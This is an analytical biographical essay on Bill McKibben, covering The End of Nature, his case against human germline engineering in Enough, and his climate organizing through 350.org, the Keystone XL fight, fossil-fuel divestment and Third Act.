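# Bill McKibben: environmental writer, climate organizer and critic of human enhancement and AI

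## Early career and The End of Nature

Bill McKibben (born 1960) is an American journalist, author and climate campaigner. His first book, *The End of Nature* (1989), introduced many general readers to global warming, and he later helped found the campaign groups 350.org and Third Act. He also opposed the genetic enhancement of children in *Enough* (2003), and since 2023 he has called for slowing or stopping the development of artificial intelligence.

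In *Nature's Prophet* (2013), a study for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Matthew Nisbet describes McKibben as a "knowledge journalist", a writer who translates complex research for the public and often champions a cause. Nisbet credits him with being among the first to call attention to climate change and with changing how environmental groups practise politics. But he faults McKibben for arguing from a vision of the future that reflects his own values, when a broader set of choices might have drawn in people of different politics. The complaint has some force, because McKibben set out those values in his twenties, in a book about what warming meant, almost two decades before he organized a global campaign about it.

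### From the Crimson to the Adirondacks

McKibben grew up in Lexington, Massachusetts, the son of a business journalist. As a schoolboy he covered junior high sports for the local paper at 25 cents a column inch. He entered Harvard in 1978. Christian Flow's *William E. McKibben* quotes a line he wrote before he graduated, "I came to Harvard because of The Crimson." He was president of the student daily, its top editor, throughout 1981.

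In a 2016 interview with Huw Spanner, McKibben recalled spending a couple of months in New Hampshire covering the 1980 presidential race, during which he interviewed Ronald Reagan. He described the election as a choice about limits: Jimmy Carter had asked Americans to conserve, and Reagan told them they didn't have to accept any limits. McKibben was looking back after 35 years and may have remembered the choice as clearer than it seemed at the time, but limits are a theme in most of what he has published.

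After graduating in 1982, he joined The New Yorker as a staff writer and for five years wrote much of "The Talk of the Town", the short pieces at the front of the magazine. His most consequential work there was "Apartment" (1986), which ran from page 43 to page 91, according to *Rediscovering the New Yorker* (2005), a subscriber's blog post. McKibben set out to trace where everything in his Manhattan apartment came from and where it went. The magazine sent him to oil wells in the Brazilian jungle and hydroelectric dams near Hudson Bay, and he rode the barges that carried the city's sewage out to sea. He told Spanner that a suburb hides the physical workings of the planet, and that the reporting undid this effect on him. Even New York, which could make money more or less out of nothing, depended on rivers and weather. He thinks this is why the early climate science affected him more than it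 did other people.

McKibben and his fellow writer Jonathan Schell quit The New Yorker in solidarity with its editor, William Shawn, who was being replaced. Samuel I. Newhouse Jr. had bought the magazine in 1985 for $142 million, and in January 1987 it was announced that Robert Gottlieb, the head of the publisher Knopf, would succeed Shawn, who was 79 and had been editor for 35 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Legendary Editor Leaving New Yorker* described staff members in tears. In The Awl's *The Letter* (2013), a history of the staff protest, their colleague Mark Singer describes the two writers' departure as the exit of "the conscience of the magazine", while the editor Charles McGrath dismisses that idea as part of the Shawn mythology.

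McKibben had by then spent six winter weeks at a writers' retreat in the Adirondack Mountains of upstate New York. He moved there and worked as a freelancer. The Nation's *Bill McKibben* retells an episode from those years that illustrates his outlook. Black flies swarm over the region each May and June and bite any exposed skin. Neighbors in his town, Johnsburg, circulated a petition to treat the streams with an organic pesticide, and McKibben would not sign. He explained that the flies reminded him that he was not the center of the world and was "partly food".

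### What people knew about warming in 1988

In the opening chapter of *The End of Nature* (1989), McKibben retells the history of research on carbon dioxide and warming. In the 1890s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by as much as 5°C. For decades most of the few scientists who thought about it assumed that the oceans would absorb the excess carbon dioxide. In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, showed that the upper ocean would take in less than half. McKibben adds that the concentration of carbon dioxide had risen in his lifetime from about 315 parts per million to more than 350.

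Scientists still disagreed about whether the warming was detectable yet. On 23 June 1988, during a summer of drought and heat, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident that it was. Others were more cautious. According to the December 1989 review in The New York Review of Books, climate models implied that the previous century should have warmed by about two degrees Fahrenheit, but thermometers showed about one. Stephen Schneider, a prominent climatologist who was himself convinced, trusted the models only to within a factor of two or three. The usual forecast was a rise of three to eight degrees Fahrenheit once greenhouse gases had doubled.

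Nicholas Wade (1989), reviewing the book for The New York Times in *The Sky Is Melting*, called McKibben "too glib" about ecological collapse and pointed out that most climatologists would not yet say that any greenhouse warming had begun. McKibben had anticipated this objection in the book, comparing doubts about warming that had not yet appeared to telling a woman that she wasn't pregnant because she hadn't given birth. Scientists had not yet clearly detected the warming when he wrote, but the physics already supported him, and so has the evidence from the decades since.

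The climate scientist Mike Hulme notes in *My 1989 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2024) that Schneider and the science writer John Gribbin had written about climate change for lay readers before *The End of Nature*, which is often called the first such book. Hulme considers it the first popular book to ask what human-made climate change means.

### The argument

The New Yorker ran *The End of Nature* as a long essay in September 1989, and Random House published the book the same month. McKibben used "nature" to mean "a certain set of human ideas about the world and our place in it". The main one was the idea of a world separate from people, which runs by its own rules whatever they do. He called this separateness nature's independence.

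McKibben starts from the factual premise that people now alter the weather everywhere. Earlier kinds of damage were limited in place and time. Air force jets on training runs broke the quiet over his house, for example, but they were gone for most of the day. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so even where the law forbids felling trees, the temperature and rainfall are partly the result of how people live. He infers that no part of nature is still independent of people. The main philosophical premise of his argument comes next: "Nature's independence is its meaning; without it there is nothing but us." If that is right, nature in this sense has ended, even though natural processes such as rainfall continue.

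McKibben explains why nature's independence matters through experiences more than arguments, and the best of them are in the extracts that Finch and Elder (2002) reprint in their anthology *Nature Writing*. He hikes up the hill behind his house and hears a chain saw in the valley. The noise doesn't drive the animals off, but it ends his feeling of being in "another, separate, timeless, wild sphere". A changed atmosphere, he writes, is like having that saw in every wood permanently. The loss was also religious. McKibben, a Methodist churchgoer, said he had eased his own crisis of belief by locating God in nature. Now, he thought, nature had stopped being "a category like God" and become one like the defense budget, a problem for people to work out.

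This claim about meaning is separate from the claim about physical harm. McKibben wrote that it was too early to tell how much harder the wind would blow or how much hotter the sun would shine, but he thought their meaning had already changed. Sitting by a waterfall after a dry summer, he found it as beautiful as before but more like a spillway. So even a mild warming that hurt nobody would have ended nature in his sense, and a technical fix that removed all the harm might leave the loss of meaning unchanged or make it worse.

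That last possibility drove the second half of the book, where he set out two ways to respond. In the one he called defiance, people would keep their way of life and manage the planet to make that possible. Defiant proposals in 1989 included nuclear power, giant satellites to shade the earth, and plants and animals engineered to suit a hotter world. McKibben had practical doubts about some of these. Replacing every coal-fired plant in the United States with a nuclear one would cut the country's carbon dioxide by only about a quarter, and growing enough sycamore seedlings to absorb half a century of the world's fossil-fuel emissions would take an area the size of Europe. He granted that defiance might bring prosperity and that genetic engineering would help the sick. His main objection was to the world that success would produce, which he called the second end of nature. In that world, a rabbit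 would be a few lines of code and people would be the custodians of everything alive.

The humbler way is for people to use fewer resources, have fewer children and leave some powers unused. McKibben presents this restraint as an achievement, observing that beavers can build dams but only a reasoning animal could decide not to. "Of course we can splice genes," he writes. "But can we not splice genes?" He later developed this idea in *Enough* and in his view of AI.

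If nature recovers because people choose to let it, it exists by their permission, which is a strange sort of independence. McKibben conceded this in an interview with The Harvard Crimson (1989), and said only that such a world would be far better than one in which nobody could count on the seasons. He could have claimed a bit more, because restraint would let nature work independently again, even though it would not restore the old certainty that people could not interfere. Similarly, someone who could read a friend's letters but never does leaves the friend's privacy intact in practice, though that privacy now depends on self-control.

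A reviewer in The Harvard Crimson (1989) found McKibben's argument for restraint "a bit elitist", since a general cutback in technology would fall hardest on people who don't have a house in the mountains. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books added that the Adirondack woods are a comfort only because civilization has tamed them, and that for most people in history nature has been harsh. McKibben called it absurd to expect the poor to give up a slightly better life because of the greenhouse effect, and politically and humanly impossible to condemn them to go without what others had. That answers the charge of callousness, but in 1989 McKibben, who admitted to driving forty thousand miles in one year, had little to say about how to persuade the rich to cut back.

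### A storm that people strengthened but did not make

Suppose a hurricane would have formed anyway, but its winds are stronger because human emissions helped warm the water. Has the storm lost its independence if nobody made it or can steer it?

McKibben told Spanner in 2016 that by nature he had meant "that which is not under the control of people", and he agreed in the same conversation that there is a big difference between influence and control. By that definition, warming plainly has not ended nature, because nobody controls a hurricane even when warming has strengthened it.

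So the argument requires human influence to be enough to end nature, but that would suggest nature ended long ago, because people have influenced most landscapes for a very long time. McKibben knew this about his own valley. Walking along Mill Creek, he passed kitchen chairs that a neighbour had set on the bank for fishing, and the rusted pipe of an old mill. He found such things "almost comforting". Farming there had failed because the growing season was little more than a hundred days, and the forest had grown back. Human traces didn't trouble him as long as nature prevailed in the end.

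That suggests a better reading, in which McKibben feared losing a nature whose conditions people did not set. A warmed climate changes those conditions, including the length of the growing season. The hurricane is then a mixed case, because people did not cause the storm but did add to its force. McKibben himself described waves that eat away a beach as the power of nature as altered by human power, which implies that nature still exists. "There is nothing but us" is therefore an overstatement. A weaker claim is still true: nobody can now stand in a storm and be sure that people had no part in it. That is enough to explain his sadness, but it doesn't quite justify the book's title.

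### The charge of a false divide

The best-known objection is that nature and people were never separate. Some early reviewers made a version of it. One, according to The Nation, pointed out that blue-green algae had transformed the atmosphere by filling it with oxygen long before people changed it. The environmental historian William Cronon made the classic version of the argument in "The Trouble with Wilderness" (1995), where he argued that celebrating wilderness as primordial nature repeats the dualism that puts humanity and nature at opposite poles. Hulme criticizes McKibben by drawing on both Cronon and the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that forests, soils and human bodies have always been mixtures of the natural and the made. He finds the book contradictory because McKibben calls the separation of people from nature a comfort in one place and a mistake in another. Hulme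 asks why, if it was a mistake, anyone should lament "the end of something that never was".

McKibben anticipated part of this criticism. He called the objection that people are natural too a semantic point, because he was writing about a historical idea, the one that had defined nature for people "at least in modern times". This is a fair answer to the objection about algae. It also partly answers Hulme, since losing a belief can be a real loss even when the belief was false, as people who have lost a religious faith often say. But the loss then belongs only to those who held the belief, many of whom read Thoreau and had time to hike.

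A stronger reply gives up purity and treats independence as a matter of degree. McKibben later came to a similar view. Mark Luccarelli (2007), in *Bill McKibben on the End of Nature and the Reconstruction of American Environmentalism*, finds it in *Wandering Home* (2005), an account of a long walk from Vermont to the Adirondacks, where McKibben accepts that no wilderness is pure and concludes that this makes the "relative wild" more valuable. On this view, Cronon can be right that the sharp line between nature and people was an invention, and a remote forest is still more independent of people than a shopping mall is. This weakens the dramatic claim of the 1989 book, because if independence comes in degrees, nature has shrunk but not ended. But it also lets McKibben answer a question he raised in the book and never really settled, which is what is left to fight for if nature is already over.

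### Television and the mountain

His next book, *The Age of Missing Information* (1992), was his first about a technology. As in "Apartment," he took one ordinary thing and set out to account for all of it. McKibben collected everything that about a hundred cable channels in Fairfax, Virginia, carried in a single day, up to about 2,400 hours of television. He then watched the recordings and compared them with a day he spent on a mountain near his home. According to an interview reproduced in *57 channels and nothin on* (2022), he spent several months watching over a thousand hours of programmes. He said there that he "had to do this experiment" and had begun it with fewer preconceptions than usual.

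He argued that people with more information available than any before them were losing a kind of knowledge they had once picked up from their surroundings. He partly blamed commercials, which all address "you" and your smallest desires, and so encourage the opposite of what he had learned from the black flies. The project works better as a demonstration than as an experiment, because McKibben compared an industry's entire output, including the worst of it, with one day in a place he loved, and he was the only subject. His complaint was also of a new kind for him, since carbon dioxide does its damage as a by-product, whereas he thought television was doing what its makers intended and did harm through what it crowded out.

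### Middlebury and the return to The New Yorker

In 2001 Middlebury College, in Vermont, appointed McKibben a visiting scholar in environmental studies for one academic year, to work on a book about biotechnology (Middlebury College, 2001). The book became *Enough*, and he stayed at the college for a quarter of a century. For some time he was scholar in residence, a title he described in *Wandering Home* as honorary and unpaid. Around 2010 the college made him its Schumann Distinguished Scholar, with a grant from the Schumann Center for Media and Democracy. At the time, the college described his work as giving talks, advising students, overseeing a fellowship programme for environmental journalists and teaching a course on social movements. He founded 350.org with seven Middlebury students.

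Middlebury College's current profile lists McKibben as a contributing writer to The New Yorker, which he quit in 1987. He also changed his mind about its owner, Newhouse. In a later piece, which ArtsJournal's *Bill McKibben* excerpts under a headline that includes "I Was Wrong", he wrote that Newhouse had apparently wanted to keep the magazine safe and had done so by leaving its editors alone.

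## The case against engineering human beings

McKibben went to Middlebury to write *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age*, which came out in April 2003. A year earlier, in *Why Environmentalists Should Be Concerned* (2002), he had told readers already worried about melting glaciers that human genetic engineering might be the greatest battle they ever fought. He explained the connection in a Salon interview, *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), saying he was interested in thresholds, points past which everything is different. He counted nuclear weapons as the first and climate change as the second, and thought the next would be changing the genes that people pass on.

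In *Enough*, McKibben applied to people the idea of independence he had used in *The End of Nature*. He argued that a person's life is her own because nobody else designed her. He thought modern people had little else left to give their lives meaning. Cars had loosened their ties to the place where they lived, television had cut them off from their neighbours, and divorce had made families less certain. Only the individual self remained, and freeing children from the limits of their DNA would be "one liberation too many". Talbott (2003), in *Me and My Double Helixes*, quotes that phrase to attack it. The biochemist W. Malcolm Byrnes (2004), reviewing *Enough* for a Catholic bioethics journal, regretted that it lacked the call for simpler and humbler lives in *The End of Nature*, and found only glimpses of an argument for restraint based on ecology.

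### The enthusiasts

McKibben built the book largely out of predictions by people who wanted to remake human beings or thought this was inevitable. *Design-a-kid* (McKibben, 2003), an article from the same spring, quotes several of them. James Watson, who shared the discovery of DNA's structure, wanted to prevent "ugly babies" and "stupid people". Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, imagined a devout parent ordering a child who was even more religious and better at resisting temptation. Max More, who had changed his surname to show his commitment to self-improvement, told a 1999 conference of fellow "Extropians" that it was time to amend the human constitution.

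The second chapter turned to robotics and nanotechnology. McKibben drew his forecasts about machines from the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He took the idea of the "assembler" from Eric Drexler and his followers. This imagined device would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of itself. McKibben linked the three technologies in a question that Gunning (2003) quotes in *Enough*: if robots will surpass us and nanotechnology will satisfy our wants at the push of a button, "what are we being enhanced for?"

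McKibben took the enthusiasts at their word, which made the book vivid but easy to attack. *McKibben misses opportunity by focusing on nonexistent 'bots'* (2004), a review in Semiconductor Digest, complained that the book didn't tell readers how many researchers dismissed assemblers outright. Byrnes added that McKibben had skipped a real danger, that manufactured nanoparticles might damage living tissue. Even *Germline Warfare*, a sympathetic review in The Nation, criticized mistakes in the genetics, such as "a single base pair of genes". The chapters on genetic engineering are better grounded, because scientists had already altered the genes of many other mammals.

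### Three ways to use genetics

McKibben accepted some kinds of genetic medicine. He accepted carefully regulated somatic gene therapy, which changes genes in a living patient's body without passing the change on to descendants. He also accepted embryo screening, which changes no genes. A clinic fertilizes several eggs, tests the embryos for a mutation such as the one that causes cystic fibrosis, and implants an embryo that lacks it. According to Byrnes, he wanted to restrict screening to "the relatively short list of life-or-death genetic diseases". He rejected germline engineering, which rewrites an embryo's DNA so that every cell carries the change and the child's descendants inherit it. He opposed this even for preventing disease, because he saw no obvious line between repairing a child and improving one.

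People easily mix these up. Margaret Atwood, for example, in her warm review of the book for The New York Review of Books, described choosing among embryos as "somatic gene therapy".

His case for stopping at germline engineering runs roughly as follows:

1. What people achieve and feel has meaning for them because it is their own.
2. A talent or mood that parents picked before birth is partly a specification chosen by others.
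3. Once some parents buy upgrades, competition will push the rest to buy them.
4. The technology will keep improving, so each upgrade will make earlier children obsolete.
5. The rich will buy first, and inequality will end up written into genes.
6. Screening already prevents much inherited disease, so refusing costs little.
7. Therefore society should stop here.

### The runner and the teenager

The book opens with a marathon McKibben ran in Ottawa at 41. In *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, a version published in The Guardian, McKibben (2003) writes that he aimed to finish in three hours and 20 minutes, which he thought was at the edge of what he could do. By mile 23 his training had taken him as far as it could, and the rest depended on will. He finished in 3:19:46, according to The Texas Observer's *The End of Genetic Innocence*. He then imagined that his parents had bought him genes for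 endurance. If he felt strong at mile 23, he would not know whether to credit his character or a "gene pack" that was producing extra red blood cells.

This is his best-known example, but I doubt it would trouble many athletes. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta won three Olympic gold medals with an inherited mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than normal, but he still had to ski the races. Ronald Bailey makes the general point in *Enough Already*, his review of the book for the libertarian magazine Reason, where he argues that a rock climber with enhanced strength would test herself on harder cliffs. McKibben valued reaching the limit of his ability when he ran in Ottawa, and better genes would have raised that limit without removing it.

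His other main example does not depend on effort. In an extract from *Enough*, a sixteen-year-old girl is "unaccountably happy". She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome may be raising her serotonin. If her parents also paid for more intelligence, that may be why she wonders about the cause, and she "won't be sure if even the questions are hers". A runner can respond to a better body by running further, but it is harder to see what the girl could do to make the happiness hers.

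But everyone's moods have causes they did not choose. Chessa (2004), reviewing *Enough* for the Journal of Medical Ethics, argues that the harm McKibben describes comes from genetic determinism, the idea that our genes settle what we are like, and not from design. A gifted pianist could already worry that her genes deserve the credit for her playing. Since people mostly live with that thought, Chessa sees no reason why an engineered pianist couldn't. Talbott writes, more harshly, that if altered DNA can turn a child into a robot, so can the unaltered DNA it replaced. The philosopher Michael Sandel, himself a critic of enhancement, rejected the argument from autonomy in The Atlantic (2004) on similar grounds, since the alternative to a designed child is a child "at the mercy of the genetic lottery". McKibben's own evidence supports these critics. He cites Israeli researchers who linked variants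 of a dopamine receptor gene to agreeing with statements like "I bubble with happiness", which suggests that some cheerful teenagers already owe part of their cheerfulness to a gene.

In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben conceded that parents have always tried to mould their children, but replied that growing up mostly means rebelling against that, and nobody can rebel against proteins that her own cells never stop making. Even someone on Prozac can stop taking it. This reply distinguishes genetic engineering from piano lessons, but less clearly from other influences on a child. As Talbott points out, diet, neglect and abuse also shape a body and a mind, often permanently, and no child consents to them. The reply also fails to distinguish designed genes from inherited ones, which are just as permanent.

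I think the difference McKibben was after is who did the choosing. A young woman who is proud of getting a job would feel differently if she learned that her father had telephoned the employer than if she learned that she had been lucky in her interviewer, even if both helped her equally. Similarly, a girl who learns that her parents selected her good mood finds that it came from somebody's plan rather than from luck. That is a real complaint, but it is about how parents treat children, and it is much less sweeping than the "vacuum of meaninglessness" that McKibben predicted. It also doesn't require genes to be all-powerful. Finn Bowring, in The Independent's *Enough*, asks whether parents who had paid for an Olympic athlete's genes would let the child take up music or books instead. Such parents might ruin the childhood even if the genes did nothing.

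### Two siblings, five years apart

McKibben returned to the subject in *Falter* (2019), after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. In a 2019 interview with The Intercept, *How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change What It Means to Be Human*, McKibben repeated the story of the happy teenager almost unchanged and added one about siblings. In the new story, a couple engineer their first child and return to the clinic five years later for a second. The technology has improved, so the second child gets better upgrades and the first becomes, in McKibben's words, "the iPhone 6: obsolete".

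He told the story again in Berkeley that October, this time with a price of $5,000 for each visit. *Climate Crisis, Designer Babies, Our Common Future* (2019), the Center for Genetics and Society's transcript, records that he asked his audience to assume the procedure worked perfectly and everybody could have it. Even then, the older child would be last season's model. I find this his strongest example because it survives most of the objections to the runner and the teenager. It requires only that parents, employers and the children themselves compare one model with the next, not that anyone be a robot.

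Parents would have to wait perhaps fifteen years to find out whether an edit for intelligence had worked, so a clinic that released a new version every five years would be selling an untested edit. A younger sibling with the newer version might be no more intelligent than the older one. The older child's obsolescence would then be partly imaginary, though children can suffer from imaginary rankings too.

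The same comparisons drive the race between families. George Gessert, in a mixed review for the arts journal Leonardo, quotes McKibben's warning that once the game starts "there won't be moral decisions, only strategic ones". Parents who refused upgrades would handicap their children, which is why McKibben called the upgrades "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of". He expected them to take away the parents' freedom first and then that of every later generation.

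Bailey calls this "exactly backward". He argues that good health, a strong body and a quick mind give a child more choices, and that nobody has ever consented to the genes they were born with. He is right about a better immune system, which is useful for nearly any life. He is less convincing about Stock's parent who wants a child resistant to temptation, since that edit is meant to close off some lives. His conclusion that each family should decide for itself also doesn't deal with the race, because a family can turn down an upgrade that few people have much more easily than one that everyone else in the class has.

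The race also helps answer an objection to *Enough* by the philosopher David Levy. Levy complained that McKibben appealed to what each individual stands to lose, though a limit on enhancement works only if everyone keeps to it. If private choices lead every family to an outcome few of them wanted, that is a reason for a common rule, and McKibben already had this argument available.

McKibben's argument about inequality fits less well with the rest of his case. The Princeton biologist Lee Silver had speculated that by 2350 a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", might be genetically enhanced and in control of the economy and the media. McKibben told The Intercept that these technologies would take present economic inequality and "encode it in our genes". Bailey answers that political equality never depended on equal ability, and that falling prices would let poorer parents buy what some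 children now get by luck. The fear of inequality also conflicts with the fear of an enhancement race, because upgrades cheap enough to force every parent into the race would not be limited to a hereditary elite. McKibben can still argue that either outcome would be bad, but not that both would happen together.

### What refusing would cost

In a 2019 Scientific American interview, *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, McKibben said that germline engineering offers little because screening already lets parents avoid genetic disease. This is mostly right for single-gene disorders. The exceptions are the rare couples who cannot produce an unaffected embryo, such as when both partners have cystic fibrosis. But common illnesses like diabetes involve many genes, and editing might one day prevent them where choosing among a handful of embryos cannot. When Salon's interviewer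 raised diabetes in 2003, McKibben opposed engineering embryos against problems that might never develop, calling it "the double black diamond ski slope of all slippery slopes".

He also said in 2019 that screening "doesn't let you improve your child". That claim has not held up, because by 2025 American companies were offering to rank embryos by predicted intelligence. The predictions are weak, but customers are trying to select for the kind of trait he feared, through the screening he accepted. Chessa had praised his treatment of screening as nuanced and noted that he admitted its boundary with enhancement was murky. The reviewer in Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* thought an unclear boundary was no reason for despair, since the law already treats abortion at three months differently from abortion at eight. If so, a society could limit screening to serious disease, but it could then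 limit germline engineering in the same way, which McKibben said it couldn't.

Kurzweil discussed McKibben in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and argued that a broad relinquishment of these technologies would leave a great deal of curable suffering in place. He added that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and that it would drive the work underground, to the people least likely to be careful. He did accept narrow limits, such as a ban on machines that could replicate in the wild. His argument is a serious objection to *Enough* as a whole, which also raises alarm about robotics and nanotechnology. It is much weaker against a ban on germline engineering alone, which would leave drugs, somatic therapy and screening untouched.

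### Has any society refused a technology?

McKibben had already praised restraint in *The End of Nature*, and he now offered three historical cases to show that whole societies can practice it. Between 1405 and 1430 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led fleets of some 300 ships as far as Arabia and East Africa. China's rulers then ended the voyages and made it a capital offence to build a ship with more than two masts. Japan turned away from firearms in the 1600s. The Amish still decide together whether to allow each new technology.

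The first two are poor models. Bailey points out that emperors and shoguns made those decisions, and that Japan's warrior class had an obvious interest in keeping guns away from peasants. The Japanese case is also weaker than it sounds, because the government only restricted guns, and farmers kept many to protect their crops. Neither refusal lasted, as Western warships forced both countries to open their ports in the nineteenth century. The Amish chose freely, but only for themselves, which Bailey takes as support for leaving the matter to individuals. According to The Texas Observer, McKibben readily admitted that all three examples were stretches.

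He gives better examples from closer to home in *Design-a-kid*, where he recalls how campaigners saved the Grand Canyon from a dam, and how in 1999 the American government blew up the Edwards Dam in Maine to let fish through. In both cases a rich democracy chose to go without something profitable. A dam is hard to hide, however, and in *Posthuman Enough?* the economist Norgaard (2004) warns that thousands of small laboratories could engineer embryos with the same equipment they use for permitted work. Norgaard, who thought *Enough* deserved to be the *Silent Spring* of its century, still rejects the idea that this makes a ban pointless, since societies outlaw murder even though it is also easy to commit.

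The most relevant precedent since McKibben wrote in 2003 is that most governments that have taken a position on germline engineering have so far stopped about where he asked them to. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found 75 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it. In the United States, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration in 2015 from considering trials of such pregnancies, and renewed the bar in later budgets. But The Nation's reviewer noted in 2003 that most scientists who opposed germline engineering did so because it was not yet safe, and in 2025 a San Francisco startup called Preventive raised about $30 million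 to find out whether it could edit embryos safely. If it succeeds, that objection will disappear, and the ban will have to rest on reasons more like McKibben's.

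## 350.org, Third Act and the turn to organizing

In both *The End of Nature* and *Enough*, McKibben asked people to choose restraint, but he said little about how enough of them would come to do so. In a 2013 Policy Options article, Nisbet quotes him telling The Guardian that at 27 he thought "explaining rationally all the trouble we're in would be sufficient". By 2010 he had abandoned that view, telling The Atlantic, "You need to meet power with power."

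His new theory was that leaders had heard what scientists were telling them but would act on it only when ignoring it meant losing votes, money or reputation. Individual readers can't inflict those losses unless they organize. To estimate how many people that would take, McKibben later cited the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that nonviolent campaigns almost always won once about 3.5 percent of a population took part. Chenoweth was studying attempts to overthrow governments or win independence, so the figure is an unreliable guide to how many people it takes to pass a carbon tax.

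### From a walk to a number

In 2005 McKibben began meeting Middlebury students to talk about what they could do. They first planned to march to the federal building in Burlington and hoped to get arrested there. The police told him arrests were unlikely, so in 2006 he and the students organized a five-day walk across Vermont instead. About a thousand people joined.

The next year the same group tried it nationally with Step It Up. On April 14, 2007, people held rallies in hundreds of American towns to demand that Congress cut carbon emissions by 80 percent by 2050. The organizers put materials on a website, let local people plan and run whatever events suited the place, and listed the results by city and state. In a handbook they published that year, they argued that the internet was most useful for bringing people together in person, and that changing personal habits would not cut emissions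 fast enough. The second argument was quite a shift for McKibben, who had once led a campaign among his neighbours to spend less at Christmas.

He and the students founded 350.org in 2008 to do the same thing worldwide. The name refers to a limit proposed by James Hansen and colleagues, who had used records of ancient climates to argue that carbon dioxide would have to fall from 385 parts per million to at most 350 if people wanted to keep a planet like the one on which civilization developed.

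A number made a good slogan for a group that worked in dozens of languages, since it needed no translation and a crowd could spell it out on a beach. Because the atmosphere had already passed 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the slogan also presented warming as a present danger rather than a problem for later generations. Andrew Revkin, who wrote the Dot Earth blog at The New York Times, objected that the number meant little without "350 when" and "350 how". He was right that it set a target without a plan for reaching it. The name has also become awkward, because the carbon dioxide level has reached 432 parts per million, according to 350.org's *Annual Report* (2026).

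On October 24, 2009, supporters held about 5,200 events in 181 countries. Six weeks later, governments met in Copenhagen but failed to reach a binding agreement. McKibben was there, and in *Switch to the Sun* (2026) he recalls concluding that there was "not enough of a movement" to make leaders afraid of going home without a deal. He thinks the movement's growth over the next few years was the main reason the Paris talks succeeded in 2015.

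That is hard to test and probably too generous. The United States and China had announced their own targets a year before Paris, and by then negotiators had dropped the idea of binding national quotas and let each country write its own pledge, which made an agreement much easier to sign. The marches may well have helped push the two governments to act, but they can't be credited with the switch from quotas to pledges.

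### Keystone XL

The campaign against the Keystone XL pipeline was a narrower test of the theory, because the president could decide the outcome alone. The pipeline would have carried oil from the Alberta tar sands toward refineries on the Gulf coast, and it needed a presidential permit to cross the border. In August 2011 police arrested more than 1,200 people, including McKibben, at protests outside the White House. In November about 15,000 people encircled the building. When the Senate tried to revive the project early the next year, 350.org and its allies sent senators more than 800,000 messages. Barack Obama refused the permit in 2015, Donald Trump granted it, and Joe Biden revoked it on his first day in office.

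Revkin called the pipeline a distraction because the climate depends on how much oil people burn, not on how much is in one deposit. He has mostly been proved right about carbon emissions, since Canadian producers found other routes and the country's oil output later set records. But McKibben had also wanted to show that a president would pay attention to people who were willing to go to jail, and he succeeded. Nisbet also thought the fight was a distraction, though he welcomed the wider shift among American environmental groups from lobbying toward organizing.

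### The arithmetic of 2012

In the summer of 2012 Rolling Stone published McKibben's "Global Warming's Terrifying New Math", which he built around three numbers. Governments had agreed to try to keep warming below 2°C. For about a four-in-five chance of meeting that goal, people could release no more than roughly 565 billion more tons of carbon dioxide by mid-century. The think tank Carbon Tracker had calculated that burning all the coal, oil and gas that companies and countries already counted as reserves would release 2,795 billion tons.

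The reserves held about five times what people could safely burn, so about 80 percent would have to stay underground. At the emission rate of the time, around 32 billion tons a year, people would burn the safe amount in less than 18 years.

McKibben argued that a government that enforced the 2°C limit would wipe out much of a fossil fuel company's value, because its share price partly reflects the reserves that investors expect it to sell. He concluded that the industry had to fight any such limit. He called the industry "Public Enemy Number One" and urged universities, churches and cities to sell their holdings in it, as many had done with companies in apartheid South Africa. That November he and 350.org took the argument to 21 cities.

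The arithmetic was sound, but it only partly supports divestment, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait own much of the carbon in the total and colleges have no shares in them to sell. Carbon Tracker attributed about 745 billion tons, a little over a quarter of the total, to the largest listed companies. That was still more than the whole allowance, so McKibben's point about share prices holds for those companies.

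### What divestment has done

About 1,600 institutions, with more than $40 trillion in assets, have promised some form of divestment. The $40 trillion is the value of everything those institutions own, and the fossil fuel shares they sold are a small part of it.

Selling a share does not take money from the company, since somebody else buys it. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury, at Oxford, concluded in 2013 that divestment would have little direct effect on oil and gas companies even if every university endowment and public pension fund took part. They expected stigma to have a larger effect, because it could deter lenders and encourage legislators to act. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen later modelled divestment by socially minded investors in general, and found that it changed companies' cost of capital too little to affect their investment decisions.

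Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues found more encouraging evidence that, across 33 countries between 2000 and 2015, oil and gas companies raised less new money domestically in countries where institutions had pledged more divestment. But the divestment movement was only a few years old by the end of that period, and oil companies are likely to face other trouble in countries where universities divest.

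In the study most directly about McKibben, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed some 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. They found that as his campaign spread, once-marginal ideas such as a carbon tax and a carbon budget got more attention. They call this a radical flank effect, in which a group with extreme demands makes moderate ones look reasonable. So there is weak evidence that divestment deprived the industry of capital and better evidence that it changed the debate, which is a fair result for a campaign that McKibben always described as political.

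### Third Act

McKibben turned 60 in December 2020 and launched Third Act, a group for Americans over 60, the following September. Young people had led most of the climate protests in the previous few years, and he thought it unfair to leave the job to them. Older people are also well placed to apply pressure. They vote in large numbers and own a large share of the country's wealth, and many are retired, with time to spare and less to lose from an arrest.

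Third Act targeted banks because of this wealth. Companies need loans to build pipelines and gas terminals, and the largest American lenders to the fossil fuel industry (JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America) also hold the savings of people in their seventies. Members promised to close their accounts and cut up their credit cards. In March 2023 they protested outside branches across the country, some in rocking chairs, and in July 2024 police arrested McKibben outside Citibank's headquarters in New York.

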